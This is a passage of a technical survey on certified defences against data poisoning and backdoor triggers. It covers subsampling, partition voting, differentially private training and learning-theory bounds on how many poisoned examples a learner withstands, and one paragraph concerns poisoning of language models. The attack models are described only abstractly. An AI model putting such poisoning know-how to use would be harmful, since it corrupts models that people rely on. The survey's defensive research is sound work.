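The same paper distinguishes six attack models. In three of them the attacker can only insert, only delete or only modify examples. In two others the attacker can modify examples and also either insert or delete them, and in the last the attacker can do all three. Modifying an example here means changing it arbitrarily, which is the same as replacing it. Chen and colleagues argue that knowing the attack model lets the defender issue larger certificates.

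For bagging, distinguishing six attack models helps less than their number suggests. Replacement is the worst case in any mixture of changes, so the four models that allow it all give the same certificate. The defender gets a stronger certificate only by ruling out replacement, and a much stronger one only if the attacker can only delete examples. The paper's deletion formula sets the probability of selecting a planted example to 1, evidently a misprint for 0, since an attacker who only deletes examples has planted none.

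Knowing that part of the data is clean is more useful. The defender can include all the verified examples in every training run and randomly subsample only the rest. This makes the models more accurate without adding suspect examples to any run. In the experiments, certified accuracy rose with the number of verified examples at every attack size, and it rose most when the subsamples were small.

Chen and colleagues improve on this when the attacker can tamper with only certain classes. In their test on MNIST, only the 9s were suspect. They trained one model on the clean digits, and it told 0 to 8 apart with 99.1 per cent accuracy. The vote then had to decide only whether an image was a 9, and models that each used ten suspect images did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Certified accuracy was higher than with ordinary bagging at every attack size. However, the guarantee fails if the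 attacker has tampered with a class that the defender trusted.

### Adding noise to the selected examples

Subsampling does not protect against a trigger on the test input, because every model receives the same altered input. Partly for this reason, Zhang and colleagues combined subsampling with noise. Their method, BagFlip, draws k examples as in bagging, then changes each feature of those examples, with some probability, to another value chosen at random. To defend against backdoors, it also changes the features of the test input in this way.

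The combination can also certify against more poisoned images than bagging alone can. If 1 per cent of the training set is poisoned and k = 100, only 37 per cent of subsamples are free of poison, so bagging alone certifies nothing. But a subsample contains one poisoned image on average, so the noise typically has to hide the changes to about one image. Noise on the whole training set would have to hide the changes to all 600 poisoned images.

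An approximate version of the certificate makes the gain explicit. For features with two possible values, each of which the defender flips with probability q, the KL bound gives

r < (n/k) × −log(4p(1 − p)) / (2s(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q))

where p is the vote share and s is the number of features the attacker may change in each poisoned example. This is the bound for label flips multiplied by n/k and divided by s. On MNIST with k = 100, n/k is 600. For an attacker who changes one pixel per image, the certificate is 600 times what noise alone would give for the same vote share. For one who changes all 784, the factor is below 1 and the noise contributes very little. That fits the experiments, in which noise helped against one-pixel changes on MNIST but bagging alone was better against arbitrary ones.

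BagFlip uses the tighter Neyman–Pearson search, which is harder here because the number of possible noisy subsamples is enormous. Zhang and colleagues group the subsamples by how many poisoned examples they contain and by how much closer their features are to the clean data than to the poisoned data, so that every subsample in a group has the same probability ratio. Preparing the certificates for MNIST this way took 85 hours on one processor core. Ignoring subsamples with improbably many poisoned examples cut that to 2 hours but made the certificate slightly smaller.

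BagFlip did much better than RAB, which uses noise alone, against backdoors with a one-pixel trigger. When distinguishing handwritten 0s from 1s, BagFlip had a certified accuracy of 84.6 per cent with 3 per cent of the training images poisoned, while RAB's was zero at 1.5 per cent. On two classes of CIFAR-10, BagFlip's best noise level gave a certified accuracy of 29.2 per cent with 0.2 per cent poisoned, while RAB certified nothing even with a clean training set. On all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and on the malware dataset EMBER, BagFlip's certified accuracy against backdoors was close to zero.

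### Limiting what a selected example can do

Bagging assumes that one poisoned example gives the attacker complete control over a run. Differentially private training avoids this assumption by limiting the influence of each example. At every step, the algorithm selects each training example with a small probability γ and computes how that example would change the model. It shrinks any change larger than a fixed size C, sums the changes and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the total. A poisoned example therefore affects only the steps that select it, and the noise partly hides its effect in each of those steps.

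Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, used this combination of sampling and noise to certify predictions, and reported guarantees more than twice as large as those of earlier methods. According to a later paper, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, the calculation behind these guarantees did not account for several poisoned examples being able to shift a training step further than one can. The certificates for more than one poisoned example may therefore be too large.

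The 2026 paper derives a corrected version of the calculation, then a tight bound that improves on it. For an attacker who can make R additions or removals, the paper treats each possible split separately and takes the worst result. With R = 2, for example, the splits are two additions, one addition and one removal, and two removals. Treating them all as a single case would give a weaker certificate. In the bound, the number of poisoned examples selected at each step follows a binomial distribution, as in BagFlip, and each poisoned example moves the total by at most C. A replacement is one addition and one removal, so a certificate for R covers R/2 replacements.

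On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new bound certified more than the corrected calculation did. The defender still has to train many models to estimate the vote, and both the noise and the limit on each example's influence can reduce accuracy. The guarantee also weakens with each additional pass through the data, because the poisoned examples have more chances to affect the model.

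## Can a fixed partition of the data give the same guarantee without sampling?

Bagging leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong, because the defender estimates the vote from a sample of the possible subsamples. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, needs no estimate. It splits the training set into parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part and counts the votes exactly.

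### One part, one vote

The rule uses a hash function, which computes a whole number from an example's content. With k parts, the remainder after dividing that number by k determines which part the example goes to. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. The number depends only on the example, so adding, deleting or reordering other examples can't move that example to a different part.

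An insertion or deletion therefore changes one part, and so at most one model's vote. The proof holds however a model reacts to a changed part. In the worst case, the model switches its vote from the winner A to a rival B, and A's lead over B shrinks by two. After r insertions or deletions, the lead is at least n_A − n_B − 2r, where n_A and n_B are the original vote counts.

If the vote ends in a tie, DPA picks the label that comes first in a fixed order. A lead of zero is enough for A if it comes before B, and otherwise A needs a lead of one. The certificate is therefore

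r = ⌊(n_A − max(n_B + t_B)) / 2⌋

where the maximum runs over all rivals B, and t_B is 1 if B would win a tie against A and 0 if not. With 1,000 parts, 700 votes for the winner and 200 for the runner-up, the certificate covers 250 insertions or deletions, or 249 if the runner-up wins ties.

### A replacement can change two votes

Replacing an example means deleting one and inserting another, and the two may hash to different parts. One replacement can then shrink the lead by four votes. In the case with 700 votes against 200, the certificate covers only 125 replacements, ignoring ties.

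This drawback can arise with the bank's file. Suppose the bank splits its ten records into three parts according to the remainder when each income is divided by three. The model for each part predicts the outcome of the borrower in that part whose income is closest to the applicant's. For the applicant with an income of 22, the closest borrowers in the three parts have incomes of 24, 28 and 20. All three defaulted, so the vote is unanimous and the certificate covers one insertion or deletion.

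An attacker now replaces the defaulter on 20 with an invented borrower on 22 who repaid. The part that lost the defaulter has only borrowers on 38 and 41 left, and the closer one repaid, so its vote changes to repayment. The invented borrower lands in another part and changes that part's vote too. After this single replacement, the bank predicts repayment by two votes to one.

If the bank had instead assigned records to parts by their row in the file, the invented borrower would have replaced the old record in the same part. Only one vote would have changed, and the bank would still have predicted default. Assigning records by row also raises the guarantee in the 1,000-part example from 125 replacements to 250.

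Assigning examples to parts by position works only if the attacker can't reorder the file. The definition of Gao and colleagues allows free reordering, so an attacker could change every part without replacing anything. Assignment by position suits a stored database in which an intruder can overwrite rows but not move them, but not data that is still arriving, because a planted example pushes every later one down a row.

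Label flips are easier to defend against. The pixel sum doesn't depend on the label, so a flipped example stays in its part and changes at most one vote, even though the symmetric difference counts the flip as two changes.

### Results for two kinds of attack

Levine and Feizi also built a version of DPA for attackers who can only flip labels. Because the attacker can't change the images, each model can learn from all of them without labels, and use only the labels in its own part. This version sorts the images and assigns them to parts in turn, which makes the parts more equal in size than hashing does.

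The table gives results for both versions. GTSRB is a collection of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The median certificate is the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50 per cent.

| Dataset | Attack | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | insert or delete | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 (224 replacements) |
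| MNIST | insert or delete | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 (254 replacements) |
| MNIST | flip labels | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | insert or delete | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 (4 replacements) |
| CIFAR-10 | insert or delete | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 (2 replacements) |
| CIFAR-10 | flip labels | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| GTSRB | insert or delete | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 (10 replacements) |
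| GTSRB | flip labels | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

Voting can make up for very weak models. With 3,000 parts, each MNIST model trains on about 20 images and gets half the test images wrong, but the models make different mistakes, so the vote is right 93 per cent of the time. Voting works less well on CIFAR-10, where the vote's accuracy with 1,000 parts drops to 44.5 per cent even without an attack.

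The CIFAR-10 figures of 392 and 4 come from the same paper, but the larger one holds only if nobody has tampered with the images, which all 1,000 models use to learn their features.

The extreme case is telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Levine and Feizi grouped the unlabelled images into two clusters and put each of the 13,007 labels in its own part, so the labels were needed only to decide, by vote, which digit each cluster was. This gave 95.5 per cent certified accuracy against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8 per cent of the labels. Smoothing with a linear classifier had reached 63.8 per cent against 2,000 flips. Because the task is so easy, the result reflects the images more than the defence.

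### Partition or subsample?

The two approaches compare as follows, where s is the number of examples each model trains on:

| | Partition by hash | Random subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a certificate is wrong | none | small, set by the defender |
| Number of models | one per part | as many as the defender can afford |
| Examples per model | training set size ÷ number of parts | any number |
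| Training procedure | must be reproducible | may be random |
| Largest share of replaced examples it can certify | about 0.25/s | about 0.69/s |

The last row applies the two certificates to the case where every model agrees. For MNIST with 100 examples per model, a partition certifies against up to 150 replacements, and subsampling with an exact vote certifies against up to 414. A partition by position would certify against up to 300.

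Levine and Feizi argue that giving up randomness weakens the guarantee only slightly, which is true for label flips but not for replacements. With 50 labels per model on a dataset the size of MNIST, 200 flipped labels affect 15.4 per cent of random subsamples and at most 16.7 per cent of parts, so the required margins are 0.31 and 0.33. But 200 replacements can affect 400 of the 1,200 parts, which raises the required margin for a partition to 0.67, while the margin for subsampling stays at 0.31.

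Published comparisons can hide this difference. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, report that on CIFAR-10, DPA certifies more than 46 per cent of test images against 10 poisoned examples and about 34 per cent against 20, while subsampling certifies less than 40 and 25 per cent respectively. They acknowledge that the subsampling papers cover a somewhat more general attack, but argue that insertion is the most practical one. For DPA, though, 10 replacements count as 20 changes, so its 34 per cent should be compared with subsampling's figure for 10, which is below 40 per cent. DPA may be no better on that comparison.

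On MNIST, subsampling appears to give higher certified accuracy than a fixed partition. DPA with 1,200 parts has a certified accuracy of 86.5 per cent against 100 replacements, and Jia and colleagues reported 91.1 per cent for bagging. The experiments also differed in how many images each model saw, so the use of a hash partition may not account for the whole gap.

A partition's other weakness is that training more models leaves less data for each. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) reports that on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, splitting the training set into just ten parts cut the accuracy of each model from at least 70 per cent to about 30.

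DPA also requires each model to be a fixed function of the examples in its part. Levine and Feizi sort the examples before training and use the part's number as the random seed. They also had to correct the training code they adapted, which scaled the images using averages over the entire training set, so one poisoned image could have influenced every model.

### Using each example several times

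DPA's certificate assumes that every model the attacker reaches was voting for the winning label. Some may already have been voting for another label, in which case the attacker gains less by changing them. Finite Aggregation (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) takes advantage of this.

The defender splits the training set into kd small buckets and trains kd models. A second fixed rule sends each bucket to d of the models, and each model trains on d buckets. A model therefore still sees 1/k of the data, and one insertion or deletion still reaches 1/k of the models.

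For each rival label, the defender works out how much of the winner's lead an attacker could remove by tampering with each bucket. A model that votes for the winner counts for two, one that already votes for the rival counts for zero, and any other counts for one. The defender adds up the buckets, most damaging first, and counts how many fit before the total exceeds the lead. The certificate is the smallest such count across all rivals.

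Suppose again that 70 per cent of models vote for the winner and 20 per cent for the runner-up, with k = 1,000. If d is very large, the models that share a bucket vote in roughly the same proportions as all the models. Each changed model then reduces the winner's lead by 1.5 votes on average instead of 2, and the certificate rises from 250 insertions to about 333. If d is small, the attacker can find buckets whose models all vote for the winner, so the certificate rises little or not at all.

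The experiments fit this. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, certified accuracy against 10 insertions or deletions was 46.4 per cent for DPA, 46.6 per cent with d = 5 and 50.3 per cent with d = 32. The largest gains over DPA were 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, all with d = 32, which requires training 32 times as many models as DPA (38,400 for MNIST).

### A second round of voting

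DPA counts only each model's top label, so if a thousand models split 700 to 200 between the two leading labels, it ignores how the other hundred rank those two. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round between the two leading labels. Neural networks give every label a score, so each model can vote for whichever of the two it scores higher. If 80 of the hundred score the first-round winner higher, the second round goes 780 to 220, and an attacker needs more than 280 changes to reverse it, instead of more than 250.

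A run-off also gives the attacker more options. They could knock the winner out in the first round by lifting two rivals above it, or bring into the second round a third label that does better against the winner than the runner-up does. The certificate is based on whichever route needs the fewest changes. Knocking out the winner usually needs many, because each vote moved from it to one rival cuts its lead over that rival by two but its lead over the other by only one.

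The second round needs no extra training. Adding it to DPA raised certified accuracy by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on GTSRB, though it can slightly lower accuracy when there is no attack. On CIFAR-10 with k = 250, training took about 3 hours for DPA with a run-off and 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16.

A defender who can train more models can use DPA*, which trains d models on each part with different random seeds and averages their scores. The next table compares the methods, with attack sizes converted to replacements. All methods except plain DPA use d = 16.

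| Dataset and k | Replacements | DPA | Finite Aggregation | Finite Aggregation with run-off | DPA* with run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 200 | 61.8% | 62.4% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 5 | 46.4% | 48.9% | 51.2% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 10 | 34.0% | 37.6% | 40.7% | 39.5% |
| GTSRB, 50 | 5 | 74.2% | 74.7% | 75.6% | 77.8% |

The paper's headline gain is much larger than any of these. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, DPA* with a run-off certifies 47.6 per cent of images against 20 insertions or deletions, 27.7 points more than Finite Aggregation. Little of that gain can come from the run-off, which adds at most 3.7 points to DPA* on this dataset. The same method certifies only 27.5 per cent with d = 16, which is odd because doubling d makes almost no difference on GTSRB. The gains in the table are probably a better guide to what defenders can expect.

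### One poisoned set for every test input

The certified accuracies so far again assume that the attacker tailors the poison to each test input. To certify against a single poisoned set, Chen and colleagues (2022) search for the models, within the attacker's budget, whose training data the attacker could tamper with to overturn the most predictions. This problem is NP-hard, so for large test sets they split the inputs into batches, solve each batch separately and add up the results. The total is still a valid bound, but a looser one, because it allows a different poisoned set for each batch.

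For 50 CIFAR-10 models and an attacker who can reach a quarter of them, this raised certified accuracy from 38.8 to 43.4 per cent. The gain was smaller when the attacker could reach fewer models. For a single insertion or deletion, Wang, Levine and Feizi found a difference of less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and none on MNIST. Letting the attacker tailor the poison to each input therefore exaggerates the threat fairly mildly, at least on these benchmarks.

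Chen and colleagues also introduce hash bagging, which removes DPA's link between the number of models and the amount of data each one gets. The defender splits the whole training set into parts of the desired size, once with each of several hash functions, and trains a model on every part. For each hash function, an insertion or deletion affects at most one model and a replacement affects at most two.

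They compare hash bagging with ordinary bagging in which the defender draws the subsets at random once and keeps them fixed. Drawing 100 subsets of 500 images from CIFAR-10 puts the average image in one subset, but by chance a few images end up in six or seven. An attacker who replaces those can reach most of the models with about ten changes. With 100 models and a budget of 5, certified accuracy was 18.8 per cent for ordinary bagging and 54.0 per cent for hash bagging. With a budget of 10, the figures were zero and 45.7 per cent.

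Overlapping parts did not make hash bagging more robust. Its certificates were strongest when the parts covered the training set exactly once, as in DPA. In hash bagging, an attacker can design an example that every hash function assigns to the part most useful to the attack. In Finite Aggregation, by contrast, the choice of bucket determines all d models that train on the example.

### Making do with less data, or fewer parts

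Training many models need not take more computation than training one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, made each network narrower as the number of parts grew, since a model with less data needs less capacity. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, sixteen small networks took 2.9 hours to train in total, while one large network took 5.3 hours. Classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds with the sixteen networks and 14 seconds with the large one. With sixteen parts, the defence can certify against at most eight insertions or deletions, or four replacements, in a training set of 1.28 million images.

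Partitioning can fail when labels are scarce. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. On one dataset with seven classes, splitting the labels into 281 parts left each model with four labelled nodes on average. With 80 parts, the models' vote was right about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for a single model trained on all the data.

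Their remedy is to have each model predict labels for more nodes and then train on its own predictions. This is safe because the predictions depend only on the labels in that part and on data the defender already trusts, so a poisoned label still affects only one vote. It brought accuracy back to around 80 per cent. Gosch and colleagues also certify against changes to the links between nodes. Replacement again has a larger effect, because modifying a link affects two parts, while adding or deleting a link affects one.

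Some attackers want one particular wrong answer, which can be harder to achieve than just any wrong answer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) computes how many changes it takes to make a chosen word win the vote among language models. In a vote of 700 to 200, making a word with no votes win takes about 350 insertions or deletions, compared with about 250 to dislodge the winner. The difference matters for text because many changes of wording are harmless and only a few outputs would do damage.

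The exact certificates for label flips by Mohgaonkar and colleagues raise the question of whether to partition the data so finely. They calculate how many flips would change each model's vote to each label, then find the fewest flips that would change the outcome of the vote. On MNIST, the median certificate was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. In several of their tests, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than the vote. These results hold for extremely wide networks with strong regularization, which limits the influence of any one label, and they don't cover replaced examples.

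## How much replacement can any learner withstand when a perfect rule exists?

Subsampling and partitioning give each prediction a certificate, but neither guarantees in advance that many of the certificates will be useful. That depends on how lopsided the votes are, which the defender learns only after training the models. Learning theory can bound how many test inputs an attacker could spoil and determine whether any other learner would do better. The cleanest results assume that a perfect rule exists, so every error comes from the attack or from having too little data.

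### Learnable classes and VC dimension

In PAC learning, the learner starts with a class of possible rules. In the realizable case, some rule in the class labels every input correctly. The class is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ, some number of random examples is enough for the learner to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule with error at most ε, whatever distribution the examples come from.

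The number of examples this takes depends on how flexible the class of rules is. The usual measure is the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Suppose the bank considers only rules of the form "people repay if they earn more than t". A single income can get either label, depending on t. With two different incomes, no choice of t predicts that the lower earner will repay and the higher earner will default, so d is 1. For rules that divide a plane with a straight line, d is 3.

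In 1994, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published an algorithm whose average error is at most d/(n + 1) after n clean examples. With d = 3, about 300 examples are enough to bring that average down to 1 per cent.

### Budgets that grow more slowly than the data

Gao and colleagues prove that every PAC learnable class stays learnable under instance-targeted replacement if the budget b grows more slowly than the number of examples m. Their simplest defence picks √(m/b) examples at random and trains only on those.

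A subsample of k examples includes a replaced one with probability at most kb/m, which for this choice of k is √(b/m). With m = 1,000,000 and b = 100, the learner trains on 100 examples and has at most a 1 per cent chance of picking a replaced one. If b grows like the square root of m, more data allows a larger subsample and lowers the bound on this risk. As m goes from a million to ten billion, the subsample grows from 32 examples to 316 and the bound falls from 3.2 per cent to 0.32 per cent.

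This works only if the adversary can't see the random bits. An adversary who knew which 100 examples the learner would pick could use its budget of 100 to replace them all. The method also gives no certificates.

Gao and colleagues defend against an adversary who does know the random bits by taking a vote among models trained on √(bm) disjoint parts of the training set. In the same example, this gives 10,000 parts of 100 examples each, and 100 replacements can affect at most 1 per cent of the parts. If each clean part is large enough to produce, with 99 per cent probability, a model with 1 per cent error, then the vote is correct on at least 88 per cent of test inputs, with a certificate that covers all 100 replacements.

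If the adversary can reorder the file, the defender has to use hashing, as in DPA. Each replacement can then affect two parts, but the proof counts only one, so the theorem holds with different constants and the certificates should be half as large as the paper's formula gives.

The defence needs a lot of data. Each part has √(m/b) examples, so if the base learner needs 1,000 clean examples, the defence can tolerate only one replacement per million examples.

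### When the attacker controls a fixed share

Gao and colleagues also prove that the condition on the budget is necessary. Their counterexample has inputs on two circles in three-dimensional space, one directly above the other, with the origin halfway between. Points on the upper circle are positive and those on the lower are negative, so a horizontal plane through the origin separates them perfectly.

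To attack a point on the upper circle, the adversary flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the diametrically opposite arc of the lower circle. A tilted plane through the origin then fits the altered data perfectly but misclassifies the target. A PAC learner must be able to learn this tilted rule too, because it might have been the true one.

A learner that may output any function could try to treat the middle of such an arc differently. The adversary therefore shifts the arc at random, so the target could be anywhere inside it.

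This attack works with any constant share of the data, however small. If a learner reaches an error of one in 6,000 with 95 per cent probability on every such problem, an adversary who flips 1 per cent of the labels can make it get the target wrong at least 90 per cent of the time. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same, because the number of false labels in the arc grows too.

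### Rare inputs

That result leaves open what error a learner can achieve when the adversary can replace a fixed share η of the examples. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the lowest possible error is of order dη. One learner achieves this error, and no learner can do better on every distribution.

The lower bound comes from inputs rare enough for the adversary to control completely. The construction uses d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. All but one have probability η/2 each, and the last has the remaining probability. The labels are random, so the label of one input gives no information about the labels of the others.

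With 10,000 training examples, η = 1 per cent and d = 11, there are ten rare inputs, and each appears about 50 times. The adversary can replace 100 examples, which is almost always enough to relabel every appearance of whichever rare input comes up at test time. The training set then contains no evidence of that input's true label, so the learner is wrong every time if it follows the labels it sees and half the time if it guesses. The rare inputs make up 5 per cent of test cases, so the error is at least about 2.5 per cent whatever the learner does. The attack only needs to flip labels, and it works even if the learner's random bits are hidden from the adversary.

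The factor d arises because the attacker can tailor the poisoned training set to each test input. An attacker who had to choose one poisoned training set for all test inputs would have to divide the budget among the ten rare inputs, and could fully relabel only about two of them. This is why the best average error under nasty noise is of order η, without the factor d.

### A learner that ignores small patterns

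The matching learner is again a partition vote, but with parts of a different size. Hanneke and colleagues split the data into about 7ηn consecutive parts of about 1/(7η) examples each. The adversary can replace ηn examples, so it can alter at most a sixth of the parts, allowing for rounding.

Let e be the average error of a model trained on one clean part. For a random test input, the chance that a sixth or more of the clean models are wrong is at most 6e, by Markov's inequality. Otherwise, fewer than a sixth are wrong before the attack and the adversary can spoil at most another sixth, so the majority is still right. The error under attack is therefore at most 6e. With the algorithm of Haussler and colleagues, e is at most 7ηd, so the error under attack is at most 42ηd.

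Gao and colleagues made the parts so large that the adversary could affect only a vanishing share of them. Hanneke and colleagues let the adversary affect a constant share and relied on the unaffected parts to outvote the affected ones. With their method, a base learner that needs 1,000 clean examples can tolerate one replacement per 7,000 examples instead of one per million.

One paper proves that the error can approach 1, while the other keeps it below 42ηd. The two results are compatible because they require different things of the learner on clean data. The impossibility result applies to PAC learners, whose clean error goes to zero as the data grows. The partition vote trains each model on a part of fixed size 1/(7η), so more data adds more parts without improving any single model. The vote's clean error is not guaranteed to vanish, so the impossibility result does not apply to it.

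In the two-circles example, suppose there are a million examples and the adversary can corrupt 0.1 per cent of them. The two arcs then contain about 667 false labels, which form a consistent pattern that a learner trained on the whole dataset will learn. The partition vote trains each model on a part of 143 examples, and only about one part in eleven contains a false label, so most of the models are trained without any trace of the pattern. To be robust, a learner has to miss patterns that occupy less than about η of the data, whether they are true or false.

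Gao and colleagues tested nearest neighbours, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network, and found that methods with high ordinary accuracy could be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. They suggest that such models fit the training data closely enough for an attacker to mislead them at a single point. Dropout and L2 regularization, two common ways to limit overfitting, didn't help.

The rate dη is more useful for showing how errors scale than for predicting their size. For the circles, d is 3, so at η = 0.1 per cent the upper bound is 12.6 per cent. The lower bound, ηd/32, is about 0.009 per cent, more than 1,300 times smaller. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimize the constants. The same argument with four parts per allowed replacement instead of seven would reduce the upper bound's constant from 42 to about 16. Even then, at η = 0.1 per cent the upper bound exceeds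 100 per cent once d passes about 60.

The rate also depends on whether a perfect rule exists. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that without one, the best achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

### One rule or a vote among many

A learner is proper if it always outputs a rule from the class it is learning, and improper if it may output something else. Partition votes are usually improper. For example, if each model divides the plane with a straight line, the majority vote can have a zigzag boundary. Training on one random subsample keeps the learner proper, because the output is whatever the base learner returns.

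A bank might want a proper learner because a single rule is easier to explain to a rejected applicant and takes less computation than thousands of models. Hanneke and colleagues construct a proper learner for half-spaces, the rules that divide a space of d dimensions with a flat boundary. The learner trains models on disjoint parts of the training set, then finds one half-space that agrees with the majority wherever fewer than one model in d + 1 disagrees; such a half-space always exists.

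To make the vote that lopsided on most inputs, the defender splits the training set into more, smaller parts, which makes the models less accurate. The error bound rises to order d³η. In the plane, the proven bounds are 540η for the proper learner and 126η for the improper one. It is an open question whether a proper learner could match the improper learner's rate.

Proper learners do better when the distribution is favourable. Gao and colleagues study half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin, with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. The learner picks the half-space with the fewest mistakes on the training set. Suppose a test input lies at an angle of 18 degrees from the true boundary. Any half-space that gets this input wrong must differ from the true one by at least 18 degrees, so it misclassifies at least a tenth of the clean data. To make it fit the training set as well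 as the true one does, the attacker has to replace about half of that tenth, or 5 per cent of the set.

In high dimensions, most points on a sphere lie close to any given boundary, at a typical angle of about 1/√d, so the share of replacements a learner can tolerate shrinks accordingly. In 10,000 dimensions, the learner can certify about 99 per cent of inputs against an attacker who replaces 0.002 per cent of the data. An attacker who can flip 20 per cent of the labels can defeat any proper PAC learner on 99 per cent of inputs. The error here is of order √d × η instead of dη, because a uniform distribution has no rare, isolated inputs for the attacker to take over.

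### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A learner needs about d/ε clean examples to reach an error of ε. Under attack, the error grows as dη, so keeping it near ε requires η to be at most about ε/d. The tolerable share of poison is therefore roughly one divided by the number of clean examples the task requires.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit for every task and every test input separately. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict an input's most likely label with a fixed probability. The conjecture is that, for any learner trained on N examples, an attacker who knows the clean distribution can reduce the prediction on that input to chance with on the order of N/n changes, counting each replacement as two. It excludes learners that ignore their training data, such as one that always gives the same answer.

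The main argument considers two distributions of examples, U and V, that call for different answers on the test input. Let δ be the total variation distance between them. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell them apart. An attacker can make N examples from U look like N examples from V by replacing δN of them on average. As δ shrinks, the learner therefore needs more clean data, and the attacker can succeed by replacing a smaller fraction of it.

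Wang and colleagues confirm the proportion for some simple tasks. In one, the inputs already fall into k perfect clusters and the learner only has to match each cluster to its label. This takes on the order of k clean examples, and an attacker can prevent it by poisoning on the order of 1/k of the data. In another, the learner has to memorize unrelated labels for m inputs, which takes on the order of m clean examples and can be prevented by poisoning on the order of 1/m of the data. The paper also lists classes with Gaussian features as a proven case, but it proves only a lower bound on n there, and the conjecture also requires a matching upper bound.

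If the conjecture is true, partition voting is optimal up to a constant factor. When each part has n examples, most models predict correctly, and the vote can withstand on the order of N/n changes. Another defence could do much better only by using a more data-efficient learner. Hanneke and colleagues had already proved this kind of optimality for the hardest distributions in the realizable case.

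The conjecture is less convincing when labels are noisy. Suppose 51 per cent of people with a given income repay and 49 per cent default. A learner needs about 4,100 clean records of such people to identify the more common outcome with 90 per cent probability, so the conjecture implies that a learner can withstand only on the order of one change per 4,100 records. But with a million such records, a simple majority count can withstand nearly 10,000 flipped labels, or about one in a hundred. The mismatch grows without limit as the split approaches even, because halving the gap between the two outcomes quadruples the number of clean records needed but only halves the number of flips a majority count can withstand. No single constant makes the conjectured proportion hold for all noisy tasks, and partition voting is far from optimal on this one. For tasks without label noise, there still seems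 to be no general proof or counterexample.

The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a base learner needs less data, the defender can split the training set into more parts at the same accuracy, and the certificates grow. Wang and colleagues trained DPA's models on automatically altered copies of the training images, a standard technique called data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the models then needed about half as much data for the same accuracy, and the certified attack sizes roughly doubled. On the traffic signs of GTSRB, they needed between a quarter and a third as much, and the attack sizes more than tripled.

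A nearest-neighbour defence had seemed much more robust than DPA when low accuracy was acceptable. But DPA became about as robust when it used a similar nearest-neighbour rule as its base learner. The advantage had apparently come from the learner's data efficiency rather than a better defence.

### Guarantees that the answer is right

Predictions covered by the certificates so far may still be wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) studies a stronger guarantee, that the prediction is correct. This guarantee holds if the true rule belongs to the learner's class of rules and the attacker has corrupted no more than a stated share of the data.

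If at most b records are false, the true rule makes at most b mistakes on the file. The learner therefore considers every rule in the class that makes at most b mistakes. If these rules all give the test input the same label, that label must be correct. If they disagree, the learner abstains.

Suppose the bank believes that some income threshold separates the people who repay from those who default. For each of the five applicants and each outcome, the table gives the fewest mistakes a threshold can make on the original ten records while predicting that outcome for that applicant.

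| Income | Fewest mistakes, predicting default | Fewest mistakes, predicting repayment | Answer | Correct if at most this many records are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 4 | default | 3 |
| 35 | 1 | 1 | abstain | – |
| 43 | 1 | 1 | abstain | – |
| 58 | 3 | 1 | repay | 2 |
| 70 | 4 | 1 | repay | 3 |

No threshold fits all ten records, so if the bank's belief is right, at least one record is false. A certificate that a prediction is unchanged could never reveal that. But the applicant on 70 later defaulted, so either four or more records are false or, more plausibly, no income threshold is perfect. The guarantee of a correct answer depends on the assumption that the class contains a perfect rule.

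Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can give this guarantee on more inputs. Suppose two rules give different labels to the test input and to a fraction 2η of the training inputs. The attacker can label half of those training inputs according to one rule and half according to the other. The resulting dataset differs from a clean dataset for either rule in only a fraction η of its examples, so the learner can't determine which rule is true and has to abstain.

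The remaining region can still be large. For half-spaces through the origin in nine dimensions, with inputs uniform over a ball and 1 per cent of the data poisoned, a learner with a large enough training set can guarantee its answer on over 80 per cent of inputs.

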